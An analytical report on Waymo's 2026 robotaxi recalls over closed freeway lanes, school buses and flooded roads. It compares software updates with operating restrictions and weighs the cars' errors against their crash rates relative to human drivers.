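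Waymo's phrase "reduce exposure" suggests a measure that keeps cars away from known closures, like the steps it took in April, rather than one that helps them recognise cones. Such a measure can only prevent cars from entering closures the company knows about. As a hypothetical example, if Waymo's cars would otherwise pass 200 closures a night, and the company used schedules and reports to route them round 95 percent of these, the software would have to handle the other ten. If it misjudged one in 100, a car would enter a closure about once every ten days.

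Real results would probably be worse than this, because the two safeguards are likely to fail together. Closures missing from a schedule are often hurried ones, where the crew has also had the least time to put out signs and cones. Koopman had warned in June that such operating restrictions are "hard to pull off in practice", since a company cannot track every hazard in real time.

On 19 April, 18 May and 9 November, several cars repeated a mistake within a day, as with the towed pickup in Phoenix. Neither the June filing nor the press accounts of the November filing give the minutes between cars, so Waymo may not have had time to warn the others after the first error. Still, seven cars making the mistake in one day suggests that, in May at least, Waymo did not warn the rest quickly enough.

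### The police roadblock on Interstate 280

On Friday 6 November, the California Highway Patrol was clearing debris from northbound Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard, just south of San Francisco. Officers ran a traffic break, a rolling roadblock in which patrol cars slow the traffic behind them and hold it until the road ahead is clear. According to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, a Waymo approached the line of waiting cars and tried to get round it. A passenger in the front row filmed it edging towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitating. The officers closed the gap, and the Waymo returned to the line. Rivers adds that the car had briefly driven onto the shoulder.

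The road ahead of the patrol cars was closed, but a traffic break has no schedule, ramp sign or cones, and its edge moves along the freeway. The software had to recognize that patrol cars side by side across the lanes were holding everyone back. If it classified them as slow vehicles, it would normally try to pass them.

The June remedy probably did not help the Waymo on Interstate 280. Waymo had improved its cars' response to emergency vehicles when the software detects a possible construction zone, and a stretch of freeway with debris is not one. The improvement may have been meant for a car with police behind it, as on 18 May. It is unknown whether the car on Interstate 280 recognised the patrol cars as police, though its hesitation suggests that something in the scene lowered the software's confidence in its path.

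### California's ban and the nationwide pause

On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, an order that became public six days later. Jonathan Groveman, a department spokesperson, said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), he said the reason was the cars' repeated entries into active construction zones with workers and equipment present. He said the attempt to get past the traffic break had also contributed, and that the new incidents came after the corrective actions that followed the 18 May incidents.

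*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, so the company cannot test a fix on those freeways with nobody at the wheel. California issues a separate permit for testing with a safety driver, so Waymo can presumably still gather evidence that way. The ban will stay until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem effectively. Groveman did not say how many closures the cars must pass correctly, so the department will decide what counts as enough.

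The ban was narrower than the halving of Cruise's San Francisco fleet in 2023, because it applied to only one type of road and left the city service running. Waymo itself had taken its cars off freeways on 19 May, the day after the Bay Area entries, but in the autumn it kept them on freeways during eight entries and an update, until the state stepped in.

Waymo announced on 17 November that it had also stopped freeway driving elsewhere. It had offered freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). California's order did not require the wider halt, as Potter noted in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but it made sense because a car in Phoenix would have the same difficulty with cones.

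Waymo called the events on Route 101 "recent freeway construction zone encounters" in a statement reported in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026). *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company stressed that the events had involved no injuries or collisions, and said that it was working with the DMV to resume freeway service and had paused in other markets to "evaluate our performance".

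On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars over closed freeway lanes, and another recall over officers' hand signals. Claims Journal reported that Waymo said a car may, in unusual circumstances, enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, and that the company was still working on a remedy. For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways, much as it tightened its limits after cars drove into flooded roads. A Waymo spokesperson, quoted by Wilkins, called the two recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach".

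Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported no collisions in the spring entries, and Waymo reported none in the autumn ones. This is limited reassurance, because if each entry carried the same independent chance of a collision, 24 entries without one would still be consistent with a chance of up to about 12 percent each. The entries came in clusters, probably at only a few sites, so they provide even less information than 24 separate trials would. The risk may also vary from night to night with the number of people in a construction zone.

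### The same fault or a new one

The two recalls are similar in most of the details that Waymo has published.

| | June 2026 (26E035) | November 2026 (26E086) |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 3,871, fifth generation | 4,488, fifth and sixth generation |
| Entries listed | 13 in 38 days | 11 in 40 days |
| Description | Enters freeway construction zones and drives at speed | Enters closed freeway lanes and continues driving |
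| Stated cause | Failing to recognise the zone, or giving other hazards priority | "Improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes |
| Remedy | New software, on all cars by 29 June | In development; cars stay off freeways |

Wilkins credits the phrase about recognising lanes in the November column to the DMV but links it to the recall filing, so it is probably Waymo's wording. If so, recognition was a stated cause in both recalls. The cars on 9 November also made the same error as the cars on 18 May, driving past cones into lanes closed for construction.

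The underlying fault may still have changed. The published accounts describe no entries into closed lanes or construction zones from July to September, although Waymo's cars were back on freeways for 14 weeks before 1 October. If there were none, the June software may have worked until a later release made recognition worse, as the August 2025 release did around school buses. But Waymo's review may only cover events from 1 October. Federal crash reports would not show entries without a collision, so outsiders have no independent record of the summer.

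The sixth-generation cars may be another source of new errors, since their different sensors could lead the same software to make different mistakes. Waymo left them out of the June recall because they could not yet drive on freeways without a driver, and their inclusion in November suggests that this had changed. They are unlikely to explain all the new errors, because the November recall also covers the fifth-generation cars, all of which had received the June remedy.

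The June remedy probably did not fix the problem fully. It was meant to improve the recognition of construction zones, but within about four months Waymo was reporting cars in closed lanes again. The remedy may still have reduced the problem. The number of entries per day was almost the same in the two periods, but Waymo had more cars in the autumn and restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period, so the rate per freeway mile could have fallen noticeably. Waymo has not published the freeway mileage needed to check this.

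The June software may also have slowed cars that had already entered a closure. Waymo described the spring defect as driving "at speed", while the accounts of the November recall describe cars that "continue driving", without giving their speed. Each car's speed after it passed the cones would show whether that part of the remedy worked. Combined with each car's software version and whether each closure was on a published schedule, those speeds would also help distinguish a failure to recognize closures from a failure to keep cars away from them.

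## Software updates and operating restrictions as remedies

After its cars entered closed lanes, Waymo updated their software and halted freeway service. Other developers have also used software updates, operating restrictions or both when they recalled cars over errors at junctions, around buses or in narrow spaces. A restriction can start within hours but leaves the fault in place until a software update, which takes days or weeks to prepare, can remove it.

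### From fleet data to a new release

Waymo's school bus recall report, published by NHTSA, gives the fullest public timeline of an update. Every affected car had the correction 56 days after the first known event, which Waymo detected through field monitoring (its checks on cars in service). A safety committee decided to release the update 38 days after that event, the first batch went out six days later, and the rollout took another 12 days.

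Engineers look for a fault by searching each car's records of what its sensors detected and what its software decided. They might search for every case in which a car passed a school bus with its stop arm out. Zoox found 62 unnecessary lane crossings by searching its driving data. But the labels in these records usually come from the car's own software, so if the software missed the stop arm, a simple search will miss the event too. Engineers can relabel old recordings with a larger network that would be too slow to run in a car, though it may make some of the same mistakes.

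Errors in how the software ranks its rules are easier to find in fleet data than errors in recognizing signals. Waymo found a conflict between its rules in its own data, while much of the evidence that its software had missed or misread school bus signals came from cameras on Austin's buses.

How engineers correct a fault depends on where it lies. If a rule has the wrong priority, they can rewrite it, and colleagues can check the change line by line. Faults in recognition or prediction usually lie in a neural network trained on examples, so engineers collect more examples of the scenes it got wrong and retrain it. Waymo presumably held its session with seven school buses in an Austin parking lot for this purpose. Retraining changes many of the network's internal numbers at once, so it can also change how the network responds to unrelated scenes.

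Engineers then run the new software on recordings of the incident and of many ordinary drives. A recording shows only what happened when the old software was driving. If the recorded car drove past a school bus but the new software keeps the car stopped, the recorded camera images no longer match the car's position, and the recorded drivers do not react to the stopped car. A simulator has to generate the rest of the scene, including how the other drivers would have reacted, so the accuracy of the test is limited by how well the simulator models them.

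Engineers can also vary the scene in simulation, for example by adding a city bus behind the car or making the stop arm swing out later. Cruise did something similar after its collision with an articulated bus. Waymo wrote only that it released the school bus update after "successful validation", and did not say how many scenes it tested or what result it required.

Waymo releases software in stages, so that an obvious new fault affects only some of its cars. A rare fault will often not show up in a small first stage. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, and Waymo linked 12 citations over 50 days to the school bus defect, or about one per 1.2 million miles. If a tenth of the fleet had run the faulty release for a week, it would have driven about 200,000 miles, and the chance of even one citation would have been only about 15 percent.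 Waymo would have had a better chance of finding the fault through its own monitoring, since cameras and police catch only some illegal passes.

A slow rollout gives engineers more time to notice a new fault, but it also leaves the old fault on the road for longer. The release that caused the school bus fault took about four weeks to reach most of the fleet, and the release of 17 September 2026 took seven weeks to replace all the software affected by the hand-signal recall. The urgent school bus update took 12 days.

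After rolling out an update, the developer has to compare the error's rate per encounter with the rate before the update. Waymo said in December 2025 that it believed its updates had "meaningfully improved performance" around school buses, but it gave no such rates, according to Shepardson (2025), in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*.

### Faults that arrive with an update

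A regression is a fault that a new software version introduces into something that used to work. Waymo's school bus fault was a regression, because the rule against impeding priority vehicles had caused no known trouble until a release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Cruise's collision with the articulated bus also involved code released only ten weeks earlier.

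Developers test for regressions by rerunning scenes that earlier versions handled correctly. These scenes tend to come from past failures, so the tests are least likely to catch a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. A new prediction method can also be more accurate on average and still produce the few forecasts that make a stationary car appear to be in a bus's way.

A test of the car's overall behaviour has a better chance of catching this kind of fault. Engineers could replay recorded stops for school buses and flag every case in which the new software moves the car before the stop arm folds back. They would not need to know which part of the software had changed. Waymo did not explain in its recall report why its tests before the August 2025 release missed the fault. The recorded stops may have included too few scenes with a vehicle that the new software would treat as blocked.

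The dates in Waymo's recall reports help distinguish errors introduced by software updates from older weaknesses. The school bus recall covers software from 20 August to 5 November 2025. The flooded-road and construction-zone recalls both cover systems dating back to 17 March 2022, which suggests Waymo did not trace either weakness to a particular release.

A developer can undo a regression by going back to the previous version, but this also removes the release's other improvements. Waymo wrote new software for the school bus fault and did not say whether it had considered going back. Going back does not help if no earlier version handled the situation properly.

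An update that reduces one error can also increase the opposite one. Suppose the software treats a vehicle as a loading school bus only when it is at least 50 percent confident. Lowering the threshold to 20 percent would prevent some illegal passes, but it would also make cars wait behind parked buses and other yellow vehicles. A car that crosses dark junctions with less hesitation is less likely to block an ambulance, but it may also cross when it should have waited. Developers therefore have to monitor both errors, even if only one has drawn complaints.

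### One behaviour with several causes

Waymo's school bus update targeted a ranking error that was one cause of illegal passes, while Austin's cameras recorded illegal passes whatever their cause. If the error caused 12 of the 19 passes recorded before the rollout finished, eliminating it would have left seven, or a little over 0.5 a week. Austin recorded about 0.7 a week in the eight weeks after the rollout. These figures are consistent with an update that fixed the ranking error but not the other causes.

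These figures are also consistent with an update that only partly worked, because six passes in eight weeks is a small number and some of the 12 citations may have come from other cities.

Some remedies guard against several causes of error at once. Since June 2026, Waymo's software has slowed a car that may be in a construction zone, however it got there. Avride's software blocks a lane change that may cause a conflict, no matter which earlier step went wrong.

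Hogan expects developers to encounter and solve the social problems of driving one at a time, "recall by recall". Waymo's record so far resembles this. Its construction-zone recall in June 2026 was its sixth, according to American Bazaar (2026), and two more followed in November. The weakness of this approach is that developers correct each error only after it happens on a public road. Simulated variations can reveal some errors sooner, but only in situations that engineers or their tools have generated.

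### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed but drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). TTNews' *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident* places the event in San Antonio, and FOX 4's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reports that the water swept the car away.

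The sensors had detected the water, so the error was in the car's response. Slowing down is reasonable for most water on a road, because most of it is shallow and a car that stops in a fast lane may be hit from behind. But puddles are hard to tell from floods, because cameras mainly capture the surface of muddy water and lidar pulses may reflect off it or scatter. The software may therefore have to judge the depth from the surroundings, such as how much of a kerb or signpost is still visible.

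Driving slowly does little to protect a car in deep water. A 2.2-tonne car with an underside of about eight square metres starts to float when the water is roughly 28 centimetres above its underside, whether it is travelling at 5 mph or 40 mph. Moving water can push the car off the road before it floats, because the tyres lose grip as the water supports more of its weight.

Waymo restricted all 3,791 affected cars by the end of the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was more likely. This was possible within a day because the restriction required no new driving behaviour. Waymo did not publish the amount of rain or the kind of forecast that triggers the controls. The company's Safety Board decided on a recall four days later, and Waymo says it filed the recall on 30 April.

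The restriction does not change how the car responds to deep water. A car that met deep water on a fast road outside the restricted times or places could still slow down and drive into it. Flash floods are hard to forecast street by street, a storm upstream can flood a road where little rain has fallen, and a burst water main can flood one on a dry day. Riders also lose service, or take slower routes, in the bad weather when they may most want a taxi.

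On 11 May, NHTSA told Waymo in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) that the company had not described the remedy and had to file an amended report. The final software was still in development then, and it is unclear whether Waymo has since finished it. In the construction-zone recall, Waymo supplied the missing details in an amendment 15 days after its first report.

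The final software has to stop the car at the water's edge and then find a way to turn round, pull off the road or get help, because a car standing in a 40 mph lane during a storm is also a hazard. NHTSA reminded Waymo that it must file the usual eight quarterly progress reports, followed by three annual ones. These could show when the cars got the new software, but not how well it recognises deep water.

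### Other ways to restrict a fleet

Developers and regulators have used, or proposed, several other restrictions:

- **Fewer cars.** Cruise halved its San Francisco fleet in 2023 at the state's request. With half the cars on the road, a fleet meets about half as many fire engines, but each car is as likely to make an error as before. Riders lose service everywhere, including on trips that carried little risk.
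- **Barred turns.** Cruise stopped making unprotected left turns after its 2022 collision. This is a reliable restriction because the map shows where the turns are. Its cost is longer routes, and a car that makes three right turns to avoid one left turn passes more crossings.
- **Lower speeds.** Zoox kept its vehicles where speeds stayed below 40 mph for about a week in 2025. That suited a fault that appeared only above 40, and would have done nothing for its later lane crossings at junctions.
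- **Excluded roads.** Waymo restricted freeway driving three times in 2026 and paused its use of railway crossings. Cars stay away from the hazard, but they have to take other roads that carry risks of their own.
- **Excluded hours.** Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving when school buses were out, which would have halted service in both rush hours. Waymo refused because it believed its software updates were sufficient, as Axios reported.
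- **Temporary exclusion zones.** These keep cars away from a fire or a shooting without affecting the rest of the city. They work only after someone has reported the scene and the company has acted on the report.

The freeway restrictions show how much operating limits can lengthen trips. Before Waymo offered freeway rides, people in San Francisco and Los Angeles complained about how long its cars took to cross the city, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. The first restriction came about five months after those rides began. A 15-mile trip takes 15 minutes at a steady 60 mph and 36 minutes at 25 mph. The slower trip also takes the car past junctions, pedestrians and school buses that it would not meet on a freeway.

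A company loses income while an expensive restriction lasts, so it has a reason to finish the software quickly, but also to lift the restriction too early, as Waymo may have done after its cars entered closed freeways in April. The flood restriction probably costs much less because it matters only in certain weather, so the company is under less pressure to replace it.

How well a restriction works depends mainly on whether the company can predict where and when the danger will occur. It can find left turns on a map and school bus hours on a timetable. Floods and roadworks are only partly predictable. An officer who stops traffic to clear debris gives no notice, so the only remedies are better software or taking the cars off that type of road.

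### Fifteen recalls compared

The table counts days from the first event that the company or NHTSA described until every affected car had the new software. It omits Zoox's March 2025 recall, which concerned hard braking.

| Recall | Stage at fault | Remedy | Days to fix | Reported again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai 2022, shutdown after a turn | False alarm in a position check | Software | 1 | None known |
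| Cruise 2022, left turn | Wrongly predicted | Turns barred, then software | 33 | None known |
| Cruise 2023, articulated bus | Wrongly predicted | Software | 2 | None known |
| Waymo 2024, towed pickup | Wrongly predicted | Software | 32 | None known |
| Waymo 2024, utility pole | Pole given a low damage score | Software and map | 16 | None known |
| Waymo 2025, gates and chains | Detection or response | Software | 753 | None known |
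| Zoox 2025, car in driveway | Wrongly predicted | Service halted, speed limited, then software | 9 | None known |
| Zoox 2025, fallen rider | Software lost track of the person | Service halted, then software | 13 | None known |
| Zoox 2025, lane crossings | Misclassified cars, late route changes, clumsy clearing of junctions | Two software updates | 115 | Unclear |
| Waymo 2025, school buses | Wrong rule given priority | Software | 56 | Yes, at least seven passes in Austin |
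| Avride 2026, sideways manoeuvres | Overconfident choice of path | Software | About 60 to 120 | Possibly |
| Waymo 2026, flooded roads | Car slowed instead of stopping | Weather limits and maps | Restricted the same day; no confirmed software fix | Unclear |
| Waymo June 2026, construction zones | Misclassified, or wrong rule given priority | Freeways restricted, then software | 79 | Yes, 11 entries |
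| Waymo November 2026, closed lanes | Misclassified | Freeways barred | Software in development | Yes, three entries after a stopgap update |
| Waymo November 2026, hand signals | Officer's order dropped | Software | Start date unknown | Too early to tell |

Four of the recalls were caused only by a wrong prediction, and the companies fixed all four within 33 days, with no known repeat. The confirmed repeats involved school buses and closed freeway lanes, where the same illegal behaviour can have several causes. But school bus cameras and highway crews also make those errors easier to detect, so the table cannot show how much of the difference in known repeats is due to the remedies.

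A report that no repeats are known is weak evidence that a software update has fixed an error. Cruise recorded one collision in 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. To be 95 percent confident that its new software had a lower collision rate, Cruise would have needed about 370,000 of these turns without a repeat. It published no such count before it stopped carrying passengers.

Repeated errors do not prove that a remedy failed, because the fleet may have grown. Waymo's 2024 recall over the towed pickup covered 444 cars, and each of its November 2026 recalls covered 4,488. If each car drives as far as before, the error rate per mile has to fall by about 90 percent to keep the number of incidents level. Closer attention also brings more reports, as in the NHTSA investigation of Waymo that grew from 22 incidents to 367 reports.

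The counted number of days to a fix is often a minimum, because an earlier event may have gone unnoticed, as NHTSA suspected in the school bus case. The date a company announces a recall is an even less reliable guide to when its cars became safer. For example, Waymo filed its recall over gates and chains more than four months after every car had the update.

Companies also decide which errors to treat as safety defects, unless NHTSA steps in. Waymo changed how its cars cross dark junctions after the San Francisco power cut, but that change is not among its eight recalls. Tesla has no entry in the table, although its robotaxis have also hit a chain and a pole.

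## How the errors compare with human driving

Waymo often answers complaints about its cars by citing their crash record. After a school bus incident in January 2026, it told an Austin television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers, as Koopman noted. The argument behind this answer has three steps:

1. Per mile, driverless cars crash less often and injure fewer people than human drivers do.
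2. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and get in the way of ambulances.
3. The driverless cars' errors therefore do not outweigh their benefit.

NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argues that policy should advance safety rather than seek perfection. Jonathan Adkins, who leads GHSA, an association of state highway safety offices, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record.

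### Crash rates per mile

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published rates.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
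| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Air bag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of miles driven on ordinary streets in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police. The comparison leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes, and does not adjust for the time of day.

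Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), checked the claim with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They read the description of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 percent fewer (95 percent confidence interval: 60 to 75 percent). Waymo's rate was only 35 percent lower in San Francisco and was 3 percent higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on two crashes.

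Nearly half of the 64 cars had nobody on board, so there were fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimates that empty cars explain about 42 percent of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that injure someone. But air bags open whether or not anyone is inside, as The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* points out, and Waymo's advantage in air bag deployments is about as large as its advantage in injuries. Empty cars therefore cannot account for most of the difference.

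The Argument was responding to Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026). His doubts are reasonable about deaths and about companies other than Waymo. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would be involved in only about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, too few to detect anything but a very large difference. No other robotaxi company publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. The first step of the argument is therefore well supported for Waymo on city streets, but unproven for its freeway driving and for its competitors.

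The human average is also a modest standard. Teoh and colleagues note that this average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a car safe. Waymo reports a comparison with a better group, human drivers in cars from model years 2018 to 2021. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than that group.

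### How often people pass school buses

Every year NASDPTS, an association of state school transport directors, asks bus drivers to count the vehicles that illegally pass them on one day. In 2026, 101,334 drivers in 39 states and the District of Columbia counted 56,024 illegal passes, according to School Bus Fleet's *2026 NASDPTS Survey* (2026). That is 0.55 per bus, the lowest rate since the survey began in 2011. Scaled up to all buses and a 180-day school year, the count comes to more than 38.4 million.

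Human drivers in Texas do worse than driverless cars around stopped school buses. In April 2024, the state's bus drivers reported an average of 1.3 illegal passes per bus in a day, according to TexEdNews' *Stopped Texas School Buses Were Illegally Passed an Average of 1.3 Times*.

The survey does not count the vehicles that stopped correctly. The psychologist Michael Hout raised this problem in School Transportation News' *Illegal School Bus Passing Numbers Indicate Decrease Still Too Many*, and added that bus drivers make mistakes when counting passes. The survey therefore shows that human drivers pass school buses very often, but not how likely a driver is to pass a bus when they meet one.

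Waymos in Austin appear to have passed school buses illegally more often per vehicle than human drivers did, although Waymo's safety chief said in January 2026 that the company's performance around school buses was "superior to human drivers", according to Blad. Between mid-August 2025 and 10 February 2026, cameras in Austin recorded about 8,000 illegal passes by human drivers and 25 by Waymos. School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* divides these by the number of vehicles, which gives one pass for every 263 ordinary vehicles in greater Austin and one for every four Waymos, a ratio of about 65 to 1. Koopman assumed 200 Waymos and a smaller area, and got a ratio of about 12 to 1.

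Both ratios are too high, because a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. In autumn 2025 Waymo's fleet of some 3,000 cars drove about two million miles a week, or about 650 miles per car. If a private car drives 220 miles a week, the ratios per mile are about 22 and 4. The November 2025 update roughly halved Waymo's weekly passes, so counting only the period after it would lower the ratios to about 11 and 2. Even at the lowest ratio, Waymo does worse than human drivers. Missed passes don't obviously favour either group, because the same cameras recorded both. But robotaxis may meet more or fewer school buses per mile than other cars, and only Waymo could know by how much.

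### Passes per encounter

The fairest measure is the share of encounters with a loading school bus that end in an illegal pass. Waymo has said only that its cars have thousands of these encounters a week, so the calculations that follow use invented numbers.

If Waymo's cars met 3,000 loading buses a week, they would have met about 21,400 over the 50 days in which the company linked 12 citations to its software defect, or one citation per 1,800 encounters. But citations undercount illegal passes. If only a quarter of the buses were in places where cameras or officers record offences, the 12 citations would have come from about 5,400 encounters, or one per 450.

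For human drivers, suppose that 200 vehicles a day meet each bus while its signals are on, or five at each of 40 stops.

| Count of human passes | Passes per bus per day | Encounters per pass |
|---|---|---|
| National survey, 2026 | 0.55 | about 360 |
| Texas survey, 2024 | 1.3 | about 150 |
| Austin citations, 2025–26 | about 0.14 | about 1,400 |

The last row spreads the 8,000 camera-recorded passes over Austin's 519 buses and about 110 school days, which gives a rate about a ninth of the Texas survey's. Austin's drivers may be more careful than other Texans, but police also confirm each offence on video, while the survey relies on forms filled in by bus drivers. Comparing Waymo's citations with the survey would therefore make Waymo look better than it should. Compared with Austin's citations, the hypothetical Waymo rate is slightly better than the human one at one in 1,800 and about three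 times worse at one in 450. Waymo has not made public the numbers needed to work out its actual rate.

The same approach shows how much evidence is needed to show that a fix works. If the true rate of illegal passes is *p*, the chance of *n* encounters in a row without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when *pn* is about 3, so *n* clean encounters give 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate as high as one in 1,800 takes about 5,400 clean encounters, which the invented fleet would complete in under two weeks.

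Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026, according to St-Pierre. About 20 school weeks passed between then and NHTSA's recall query in November. At 3,000 encounters a week, a quarter of them under enforcement, that would be 15,000 encounters without a citation and a rate below one in 5,000, at least 11 times lower than one in 450. This would be strong evidence of improvement, provided that no later release had changed the behaviour.

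### Delays and near misses

Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's crash data incomplete. The federal reports behind the data leave out most delays. Waymo answers that it counts every collision in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars. That count covers the danger to the traffic behind, but not the delay to an ambulance held up without a collision.

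Waymo's figures imply 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had. Omitting the delays would change this result only if Waymo's obstructions had caused a similar number of deaths or serious injuries. No published case shows a patient harmed, although the cities have released too little data to rule it out. On current evidence, the delays do not come close to outweighing the benefit.

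Human drivers delay ambulances too, but neither Austin nor San Francisco has published how often this happens. The second step of the argument is therefore a reasonable assumption for ambulances and a documented fact for school buses. The Texas Tribune's comparison of collisions does not make up for the missing counts. It compares 15,872 crashes in the Austin area in 2024 with two that the city recorded involving driverless cars, which drove far fewer miles there that year than they do now.

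Near misses around school buses go uncounted for human drivers as well as driverless cars. School Transportation News' *Action Plan Puts National Spotlight on Hidden Toll of Illegal Passing* argues that policymakers should treat frightening incidents as safety outcomes in themselves, because some people still feel the effects of childhood incidents decades later. Crash statistics may therefore miss harm to a child who sees a car pass a few feet away, whether or not a person is driving it.

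### One fault in every car

Cars in a fleet share errors because they run the same software. A shared fault can make errors happen together, as in San Francisco's power cut, but it does not increase the expected number if the average error rate is the same.

Developers reply that they can correct every car at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. This is a real advantage only if the company finds the right cause, and Austin recorded more cases of Waymo cars passing school buses after the company's urgent update.

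Because the cars share software, Koopman also doubts that miles driven with earlier versions, which make up most of Waymo's total, are good evidence about the current one. Waymo responds that it assesses each release before using it and that recent miles make up a growing part of the total. About 100 million of its 271 million miles date from the first half of 2026, and its overall reduction in serious crashes rose from 92 to 95 percent over that time. The crash record has held up well across releases, but it did not reveal the school bus fault, because none of the illegal passes ended in a collision.

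### Fines and learning

Koopman points out that a human driver who keeps passing school buses risks losing their licence as well as paying the fines. Waymo paid all 25 of its Austin tickets on time, for a total of about $7,500. Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told the Texas Tribune that the Waymos "were not learning", and he took the payments as proof that the company knew what its cars were doing.

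Pickford's evidence that people do learn is weaker than it sounds. About 98 percent of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, but by Koopman's rough estimate, only about 1 percent of Austin's drivers were caught at all. If tickets had no effect and every driver was equally likely to get one, about 1 percent of ticketed drivers or fewer would get another in the same semester, and the observed 2 percent is no lower than that. Some people pass buses more often than others, so tickets may still have changed their behaviour, but we can't tell from this figure.

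The district's yearly totals are also inconclusive. School Transportation News reported that illegal passes fell from between 10,000 and 12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after the cameras arrived. But according to Fox 7 Austin, the district had already issued more than 7,000 citations by mid-January, with half the school year left.

A $300 ticket puts no real pressure on a company of Waymo's size. Regulators can impose stronger penalties on a whole fleet, such as California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving. These work more slowly than a ticket but affect every car, which suits a fault that all the cars share.

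### Children, patients and the cost of a pause

The people most exposed to these errors, such as children at a bus stop and patients waiting for an ambulance, did not choose to ride in a driverless car. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an objection that compares the cars to a new cancer drug, whose manufacturer cannot excuse deaths in a trial by saying that the patients would have died of cancer anyway. The comparison is persuasive because drug trials require consent, which road users have not given. But it also supports the developers' case, since doctors can stop a trial early when a drug works so well that withholding it would be wrong. Children also benefit from the lower crash rate when they are pedestrians.

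Whether the errors outweigh the benefit depends on what would replace Waymo's trips. Austin's school district wanted Waymo to stop driving for about eight hours on school days. In Austin, Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.25 for human drivers. If the pause had shifted 30,000 miles a week (an invented figure) from Waymo to human drivers, it would have caused about one extra injury crash every 12 weeks. Without the pause, Waymo's cars would have made about 18 illegal passes in 12 weeks at their autumn 2025 rate.

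The pause would therefore have prevented more injuries than it caused only if more than one in 18 passes injured someone. That is implausible for ordinary passes, because at that rate human drivers would injure about two million people a year around school buses. School Bus Fleet reports that five children died while getting on or off school buses in the 2025–26 school year, which is at most one death per 7.7 million illegal passes. Waymo's passes may have been more dangerous than average, since some happened while children were crossing, but the pause would have reduced injuries overall only if they were vastly more dangerous.

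Koopman rejects this reasoning. He argues that being a safe driver doesn't give anyone permission to break the law, and that a robotaxi should be at least as safe in each situation as a careful and competent human driver. Applied strictly, his standard could keep a car off the road because of one rare error, even if the car would save lives overall. His practical proposals are harder to dismiss. Waymo could have treated every stopped school bus as loading, avoided known bus stops at the scheduled times, or put safety drivers in its cars near schools. Austin's school district has had a bus-tracking app since 2016. Measures like these would have reduced Waymo's mileage far less than the pause the district asked for.

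Waymo's crash record is a good reason to let it operate, but it does little to excuse an error that the company could easily have avoided without stopping service.

### What developers would have to publish

A real comparison needs the number of times the cars met each situation as well as the number of errors:

- **School buses:** encounters with active signals and illegal passes found in the company's own records, by month, city and software version.
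- **Emergency vehicles:** encounters in which a car had to give way, and the seconds of delay it caused.
- **Stoppages:** the number, place and duration of stops in traffic lanes, and how many followed a request for remote help.
- **Closed lanes:** closures the cars met, closures they entered, and their speed inside.
- **Mileage:** miles by month, place and type of road, separating cars with passengers from empty ones.

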